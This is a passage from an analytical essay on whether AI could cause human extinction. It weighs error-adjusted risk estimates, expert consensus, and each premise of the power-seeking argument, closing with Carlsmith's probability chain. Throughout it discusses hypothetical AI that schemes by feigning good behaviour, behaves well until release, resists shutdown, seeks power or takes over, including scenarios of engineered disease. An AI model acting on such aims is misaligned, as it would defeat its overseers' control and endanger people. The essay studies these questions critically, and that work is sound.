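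The difference in speed was again the main objection, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth. Ellis and colleagues, drawing on a longer analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, answered it in stages, each of which still works if the previous one is wrong. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, most should carry an electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. If they are both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago.

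Ellis and colleagues gave no overall probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, but argues that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate itself.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but people who might die in the catastrophe need P(X):

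P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the estimated risk is one in a billion. The argument behind that estimate has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

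A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument of Dar, De Rujula and Heinz has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about three in a thousand.

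Errors can occur in an argument's theory, model or calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of Castle Bravo applied sound physics to an incomplete model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Independent arguments are the best protection. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The staged argument for the LHC is stronger than its individual parts for the same reason, although its stages are not fully independent.

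The hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of its value. Most unsound arguments for safety probably concern things that are safe anyway. Jaffe and colleagues similarly observed that an objection to the cosmic-ray argument does not make a collider more likely to produce strangelets. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument, their new limit on the risk was lower than the old one. One in a thousand may therefore be far too high for the risk if the argument is flawed, but that risk would have to be below one in a million for the reported one in a billion to be roughly right.

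Allowing for mistakes raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. If an argument implies a 90% chance of human extinction from AI, and a reader who would otherwise put the risk at 1% gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound, the reader's total estimate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%, or 9.9%. Someone can therefore put the risk at about 10% while thinking the case for extinction is probably wrong.

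### What AI lacks by comparison

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew what would make the atmosphere burn, and they could use the physics of the time to calculate a limit on it. There is no accepted theory of when an AI system will acquire aims its developers did not intend, or of what abilities would enable it to kill everyone, so researchers argue over premises like these instead of calculating from them.

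A theory also lets scientists extrapolate from a weaker system to a stronger one. Measurements from RHIC fit a simple model of how collisions produce particles, and Ellis and colleagues used that model to infer that the LHC would make strangelets at a lower rate than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all. AI companies test their current models partly to learn about future ones, but they have no comparable theory of how a system's aims change as it becomes more capable.

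AI also lacks a natural experiment. Cosmic rays have repeated the LHC's collisions many times, but astronomers know of no civilisation that built superintelligence. The nearest substitute is the record of human technology, which sceptics often cite because no technology has killed everyone. That record needs Tegmark and Bostrom's correction too, since nobody would survive to report an extinction. It is still some evidence for the sceptics' view, because if inventions had often come close to killing everyone, we would expect a history of enormous disasters.

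Because of these gaps, nobody can prove that AI is likely to cause extinction, or that it is safe, in the way physicists proved their experiments safe. Nobody can show by calculation that the risk from superintelligence is below one in a billion, or even below 1%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from other risks only in degree. Its main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers often have to use contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. That is a good reason not to wait for a precise probability before acting. But the engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights and knew how a failed seal could destroy the shuttle, so they had much more first-order evidence than anyone has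 about extinction from AI.

### When agreement is evidence

Most people cannot check a calculation about strangelets, so they rely on physicists' agreement that particle colliders are safe. Miller argues that agreement supports a claim when shared knowledge best explains the agreement. Experts can also agree, or appear to agree, for other reasons. The geneticists who wrote a 1956 report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

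According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for a group's agreement when its members share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

People with different interests can still make the same mistake, so diversity alone is not enough. The 1954 study against the bacterial theory of ulcers was influential partly because its author was prominent. Physiologists also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients took for years. These influences were largely unrelated, but all favoured the wrong answer.

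Climate change meets Miller's conditions well. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes points out that thermometer records show warming since the Industrial Revolution, and that tree rings, ice cores and coral reefs independently show the same. Climate scientists also made predictions that came true. In 1980 Syukuro Manabe predicted that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more heat. By 2004 Arctic researchers had concluded that he was right. Scientific American's *Why Climate Skeptics Are Wrong* calls this convergence of evidence "consilience", a term from the 19th-century philosopher William Whewell.

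Oreskes gives less weight to agreement among computer models. In one project, members of the public ran 2,579 climate simulations, and nearly all showed warming. They could still all be wrong, she writes, because they are "variations on a theme" and would share any mistake in the basic model. She thinks someone could reject every climate model and still accept the consensus, because the other evidence would remain. The thousands of answers to AI Impacts' surveys rest on much of the same evidence, so they are more like these simulations than like the tree rings.

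Continental drift shows how a scientific community can reject a good idea. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, citing matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected this for decades, partly because nobody could name a force strong enough to move a continent, and Americans resisted the idea longer than Europeans. In the 1960s, new evidence from the ocean floor persuaded nearly everyone, though Oreskes notes that a few distinguished scientists, including the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, never accepted continental drift.

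Some people dismiss the risk of extinction from AI because nobody has described a convincing mechanism. Geologists made a similar objection to Wegener's theory of continental drift, but he had evidence from fossils and rocks that the continents had moved, even without a convincing mechanism. Extinction has not happened, so there is no comparable physical evidence, and the argument depends much more on whether a mechanism is plausible.

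Critics' motives also can't make up for missing evidence. In a later version of her chapter *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes points out that even if everyone who challenges climate science had a political or financial motive, that would not make the consensus correct. Similarly, discounting Huang's opinion because of Nvidia's interests doesn't make Hinton's estimate any more accurate.

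### How the climate panel rates its findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, from very low to very high.

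The panel has another scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Authors generally use it only for findings in which they have high confidence. When scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, or cannot measure them, the panel's 2010 guidance is to report the evidence and agreement without assigning even a level of confidence.

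A survey cannot capture these distinctions. If 90% of researchers gave the same answer, it would record high agreement whether they had robust evidence or almost none. On the IPCC's scales, a claim about the probability of extinction from AI would probably get "limited evidence" and "low agreement", with no percentage. A government would learn from that rating that scientists cannot yet say how large the risk is, not that the risk is low. The median answer to a survey tends to hide this uncertainty.

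### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, is the closest thing AI has to a climate assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

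Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that allowed it to do so. They judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required. They used evidence published before December 2025, so this judgement does not cover models released since.

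Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about extinction, and they do not try to settle the disagreement. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will use them. They conclude that the likelihood is uncertain and the potential severity extreme, and they give no probability.

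Like the IPCC, Bengio and colleagues summarise published research, put drafts through several rounds of review and avoid recommending particular policies. Their senior advisers included both Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised AI Impacts' survey. Miller asks for this kind of diversity, although advisers do not necessarily endorse every sentence of a document. Unlike the geneticists in 1956, Bengio and colleagues openly reported the experts' disagreement.

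Bengio's report was written independently of governments, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio's advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say. Unlike the IPCC's reports, the section on loss of control also has no separate ratings for evidence and agreement, so readers have to judge from the prose how well supported each finding is.

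The main difference is that climate scientists can compare their theories with more than a century of measured warming, while Bengio and colleagues had to assess systems that did not yet exist. They say the most important things missing include detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold and agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to use without mandatory safeguards.

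## The argument for extinction, premise by premise

Without a calculation like the ones physicists made for colliders, people who expect AI to cause human extinction rely on a chain of reasoning. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. AI systems will surpass humans at planning and at acting on their plans.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that their makers did not intend.
3. Most such aims will give a system reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
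4. Systems like these could overpower humanity.
5. People will not prevent this in time.
6. The outcome will include the death of all humans, and not only their loss of control.

Nick Bostrom made most of this argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave it a more careful form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, defended a shorter version in "The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI" (2024). Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is written for the general public.

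| Version | The dangerous AI | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | typically one system that gains a decisive lead, perhaps by improving itself very quickly | none | existential catastrophe |
| Carlsmith | one or many systems, with less emphasis on a sudden jump in ability | 2070 | disempowerment of all humanity, which he counts as an existential catastrophe |
| Dung | any misaligned system able to disempower humanity | 2100 | permanent disempowerment, for example through extinction |
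| Yudkowsky and Soares | any superintelligence built with methods like today's | none | everyone dies |

Only Yudkowsky and Soares argue all the way to premise 6 without hedging. A reader could accept every premise in Carlsmith's report and still expect most people to survive.

### Premise 1: machines that plan and act better than people

The best support for this premise is how quickly AI systems have improved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In October, it released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts.

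A system could be brilliant at mathematics without pursuing goals in the world. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to pursue goals before criticizing the argument. Goal-directed systems are likely to be worth a lot of money. Training may produce them even if nobody intends it, and a system that is somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. The commercial reason is the strongest, because companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

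The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks long regarded as tests of intelligence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* he denies that anyone has shown self-sustaining improvement, in which AI systems keep producing better AI systems without continuing human help. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but people designed the framework for this. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the results, and some of its changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some used to train the language model behind it. People set the objective and the test for all three systems.

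Klainerman compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the parts but have not made them sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone may fail when they add another compound. He also asks what loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) could lead a machine to discover calculus or general relativity.

He is right that improving parts of a system does not prove that the whole process can run by itself. But the analogy with chemistry is weaker than it looks, because chemists have no working process that makes life from simple chemicals, while AI companies already have one that makes better AI. People and machines run that process together. The companies can automate it one job at a time, and how much they have automated so far is an empirical question.

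Natural selection poses a problem for Klainerman's question about loss functions, because it produced brains that invented calculus without ever selecting for that ability. Klainerman can answer this because he doubts that physical processes in the brain fully explain the mind. He compares the brain to a radio, which plays music that comes from somewhere else. Readers who think the brain does produce the mind don't share one of his main reasons for doubting that a machine could do the same.

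His objection is strongest against versions of the argument that depend on an intelligence explosion, including Hubinger's worry about recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith's argument only requires AI systems to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion. A system could do that without inventing a new branch of physics.

### Premise 2: aims that nobody intended

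Developers reward a modern AI system for certain behaviour during training and hope that it learns what they meant, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong.

In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an aim that fits the reward in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to seek the keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

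Yudkowsky and Soares offer natural selection as a larger example. It shaped humans to like energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories.

Developers may also fail to notice the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well until its developers released it.

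Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be severe enough to cause extinction. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument for extinction requires systems that care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or that have another goal strong enough to outweigh that concern. He points out that many of the known examples of misalignment come from very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

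A defender can reply that understanding what people value is different from caring about it. A fraudster understands honesty well enough to imitate it. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. However, Thorstad is right that examples of small misalignment failures do not by themselves make a catastrophic one likely.

Bostrom supports the premise more abstractly with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be far cleverer than any human and have making paperclips as its only goal. In a 2022 paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that defenders of the argument use "intelligence" in two senses, which would make the argument invalid. The claim that AI will surpass humanity is about general intelligence, which includes the ability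 to ask which goals are worth having, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider its goal of making paperclips and abandon it, and a machine with only instrumental intelligence might never be able to overpower humanity.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has defended the argument against Müller and Cannon's criticism. One reply is that a system able to ask whether its goal is worth having may still decide that it is, because the standards it judges by may come from the same training as the goal. People can likewise understand the case for vegetarianism and still eat meat. Another reply is to talk about abilities instead of "intelligence", as premise 1 does. A system that can out-plan an army is dangerous whether or not it also thinks about ethics. The criticism therefore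 succeeds against loose versions of the argument but not against Carlsmith's. It still raises the good question of whether systems tend to acquire decent goals as they gain such broad abilities, which defining intelligence can't answer.

Orthogonality shows at most that bad aims are possible. Some researchers have tried to show that they are likely by counting possible goals. They argue that many goals would lead a system to scheme, meaning to feign good behaviour so that it can gain power later, while only a few would make it honestly do what its developers want. If training selects from all the goals that earn high reward, they conclude, it will probably produce a schemer.

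Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, rejects this in a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's comparison to a neural network learning four-digit addition from a sample of problems. Nearly all the functions that fit the sample give wrong answers on other problems, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail. In practice such networks learn to add, because training favours some solutions over others, whereas counting gives them all equal weight.

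This is a strong reply to the counting argument, but Turner limits his conclusion to systems that developers have not deliberately trained as autonomous agents. One commenter described a system trained for a very long time, in varied settings, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that training such a system "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think it would lead to doom by default. Companies now use rewards to train agents for long tasks, so his conclusion excludes much of what people worry about.

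### Premise 3: why most aims make power useful

A system whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it has money and computers and if nobody switches it off. The same things would help a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and he lists surviving, keeping its present goals, improving its intelligence, and getting better technology and more resources among the things that would help a system achieve most goals.

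Thorstad finds three claims hidden in this idea:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument for extinction depends on the last. Thorstad could use more money for many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing power has drawbacks. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would act irrationally if it stopped to take over the world.

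Defenders reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks and might have none of Thorstad's scruples. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can know that a machine would face few of them without knowing what it wants. He is right that drawbacks depend on preferences, but speed and the chance of success also matter, and greater ability improves both. A machine with a large, open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have far more reason to seek power than one delivering milk. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for some kinds of goal than for others, which its phrase "most aims" does not make clear.

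Critics have also attacked individual items on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals, on the grounds that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That seems right once the goal is gone. But before the change, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can foresee that losing this goal would mean fewer paperclips, which looks like a reason to prevent the loss.

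### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner once tried to settle the matter with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a value, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the agent's total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

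They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

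Turner and colleagues then prove that, under certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. In a simplified example, an agent must end up in one of four states forever, one of which is shutdown. If each state has a different reward, the four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters. The original theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that minimum to three quarters for a similar example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

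The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and knows which state it is in. "Most" refers to the number of ways of rearranging the rewards, not to how often developers would produce each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

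Thorstad objects to using the theorem as evidence of danger. He argues that it is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which explains why a hostile system would be hard to stop but not why it would be hostile. He adds that an agent that keeps its options open might use them to benefit humanity or save the whales.

He also shows that a designer could easily reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Nobody would expect this to work on a superintelligence, which would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the theorem relies on that number.

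Finally, Thorstad denies that rearranging an agent's rewards shows how the agent might easily have turned out. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it wasn't luck that kept him from becoming one, since his upbringing pushed him the other way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more arrangements that make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

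Turner has come to much the same view. In his memo he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both papers as examples.

Gallow tests instrumental convergence with a different model. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks which choices they would make rational. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, or a series of choices, he finds some bias towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. If Sia would be very disruptive, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying.

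The two models give different results partly because Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about what she does as well as how things end, while the agent in Turner and colleagues' model values only the states it visits. If Sia loves calculating digits of π, she may not want to stop in order to destroy humanity. Companies train real AI systems for particular jobs, so those systems don't have the random rewards or desires that the models assume, and we can't directly infer much about them from either model.

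Gallow's result is also less comforting than it sounds. If one of Sia's two options were to disempower humanity, his model would give an even chance that she preferred it. He refutes only the claim that rationality alone pushes almost any agent towards power. A reader of the forum post *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* liked its informal arguments but not its demand for formal proof. Defenders of the power-seeking argument can do without a theorem, but they then need evidence about the goals that training produces.

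### Premises 4 and 5: overpowering humanity before anyone prevents it

Humans dominate other animals because they plan, invent and cooperate better, and Bostrom expects a more capable machine to have a similar advantage over humans. It would also have advantages that no human group has. For example, a misaligned system might be able to make thousands of copies of itself. Klainerman mentions that OpenAI reportedly used as many as 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem.

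Carlsmith explains why people might let this happen. He expects strong incentives to build capable agents, and he expects misaligned ones to be much easier to build than aligned ones while still looking attractive enough to use. Dung adds that many developers may be able to build such systems, and that each has reason to go ahead if the others will.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute both premises in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but gave people time to adapt. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect the later stages to be slow. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Institutions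 adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes can kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system that excels on tests has little power until people connect it to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. People can do this gradually, limit what the system can access, monitor it and keep a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

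However, slow adoption does not protect people from an AI that breaks into computers, because it can spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could within months be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Some experts consider this far-fetched, and Amodei was describing billions of dollars in damage, not extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the people defending those computers will also have AI.

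Their case is strongest against predictions of an early takeover. If people take decades to hand over factories and laboratories to AI, an AI that took over by 2036 would have to rely mostly on theft and deception. Over a century, slow adoption offers less protection because AI would eventually be almost everywhere, though people would also have had a century to learn how to control it. The risk then depends mostly on whether AI systems become harder to control faster than people get better at controlling them, and neither side has shown which will happen.

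Premise 4 also depends on whether any particular weapon, disease or other method could cause human extinction. Feasibility studies, such as the one by the research organisation RAND, can examine this more directly than a general argument can.

### Premise 6: from lost control to extinction

An AI could take control without killing anyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone, mainly out of indifference. A system that cared nothing for people would use the planet's land, energy and matter for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect, much as other species have died out when humans cleared forests. As Yudkowsky put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom adds that a machine might see people as a threat, since they could try to switch it off.

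People might survive if AI systems had even a little concern for them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners.

A superintelligence might lose very little by sparing humanity, because the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light and the machine could use the rest. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just for asking, though that is the same fraction of his wealth.

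This shows that someone may refuse a favour even when granting it would take little. But rich people do give some money to strangers, and humanity would be asking to keep what it has, not for a gift. The disagreement is about whether the machine would care about people a little or not at all. If it did not care at all, saving any amount of resources would be reason enough to let them die. Companies train language models on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which makes complete indifference less likely than it would be in a machine with random goals. This training does not guarantee that a machine would value people in a way they would like.

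A further difficulty for this premise is that a machine that had won might have no reason to hunt down a few thousand survivors on remote islands, since they would not threaten it. They would then die only if its activities made the whole planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that to happen, because a machine that builds as much as physics allows would produce enormous amounts of heat. Someone who expects a machine with more limited aims could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

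### The demand for a specific scenario

Critics often ask exactly how AI would kill everyone, and they argue that the claim can't be tested without an answer. Coxon wrote in September 2026 that he needed to work on explaining how this would happen, but that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the usual scenarios are "sci-fi".

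Grey and Segerie include two detailed scenarios in an appendix. In "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a misaligned superintelligence gains the trust of governments and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases, then sends drones after the survivors. In "The Production Web", by Andrew Critch, companies automate until their machines trade mostly with one another. These automated companies gradually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, without any single machine rebelling.

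Few people expect either story to come true in detail, and each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to extinction through an engineered disease, 1% through nuclear war and 3% through something nobody has thought of, and treats these as separate outcomes. The total is 6%, although no single scenario exceeds 3%. Refuting one story therefore does not refute the general claim.

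Yudkowsky and Soares defend the general claim with a comparison to chess. Someone who plays against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves it will make. A player who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can likewise predict that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

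The comparison is right that a confident prediction need not include the steps. But the confidence in chess comes from evidence. Players' ratings are based on thousands of past games, and a standard formula turns a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above about 99%. The formula can't be applied to a superintelligence because nobody has played against one, so it has no rating.

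The result also depends on the game and the starting position. A careful child can draw against any opponent at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple for greater skill to help. In chess, Stockfish cannot win with only its king against a full set of pieces. In a contest with AI, humans would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the weapons. The dispute over premise 4 is about how far a machine could overcome that disadvantage by thinking better, so comparing the contest to a game with an even start assumes the answer.

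Chess also has an opponent that is trying to win. Stockfish plays for checkmate because its programmers made it do so. At best, the comparison supports premise 4. It doesn't show that an AI would oppose humanity at all (premises 2 and 3) or that defeat would mean death (premise 6).

Critics can reasonably ask for a scenario to show that at least one route to extinction could work. Experts can check a described route step by step, as physicists checked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If many routes failed for the same reason, such as the difficulty of reaching every isolated population, that would also count against routes nobody has thought of. But it is unreasonable to demand a prediction of the route a superintelligence would actually take, or to treat the lack of such a prediction as proof of safety.

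Premises 2 and 3 can also be tested well before any AI system can overpower humanity. If both are right, researchers should sometimes find systems that pursue unintended aims and resist being shut down.

### Whether the argument is rigorous

The six premises do not quite lead to extinction. Under premise 3, AI systems have a reason to seek power, but an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, as in Thorstad's bank example. Adding the premise that at least one misaligned system will try to overpower humanity closes this gap. If that system is able to succeed and nobody prevents it, humanity loses control, which leads to extinction under premise 6. The argument is then valid, but most of the dispute is about the new premise.

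Two parts of the case can be defended without experiments. One is a modest version of orthogonality, which requires only that a very capable machine could have a foolish goal, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that idea. The other is Turner and colleagues' theorem, a mathematical result about optimal agents. Neither is enough to predict how a system that a company trains will behave. The rest of the case depends on facts about the world, such as how severe misalignment becomes as systems improve, how much those systems care about people, and how well institutions keep control.

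The theorem can fairly be called rigorous, and so can Carlsmith's decision to state his premises separately so that critics can challenge them one at a time. The argument as a whole is not rigorous if that means a careful reader has to accept its conclusion, because such a reader can reject premises 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 without making a mistake in logic. The critics have not shown that any premise is false, either. Thorstad and Gallow show that leading arguments for dangerous power-seeking are too weak, Klainerman that nobody has demonstrated self-sustaining improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor that control is possible.

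Rejecting the argument would not rule out extinction from AI either. The argument concerns AI systems that turn against people, but people could also use obedient ones to design a disease or start a nuclear war. According to Gulf News, many AI researchers think the danger lies in this kind of misuse.

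## Turning the argument into a probability, and using it in policy

Someone who is unsure of the premises of the argument for extinction can give each one a probability. Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, and multiplied his probabilities together to get about 5%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and assigns each a probability, given that any earlier steps have happened.

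| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
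| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit these steps. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he reconsidered.

Carlsmith's chain ends with disempowerment, so someone who accepts his figures and thinks half of such takeovers would kill everyone should put the probability of extinction by this route at about 2.7%.

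Small changes to the probability of each step can change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Six steps at 90% give a total of 53%, while six at 30% give 0.07%, which is 729 times smaller, though neither 90% nor 30% is an extreme answer to a single question.

When Carlsmith entered his own low and high guesses for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspected that his friends and colleagues, most of whom worried about AI, had influenced him in ways he could not fully correct. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

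### What other people made of the same steps

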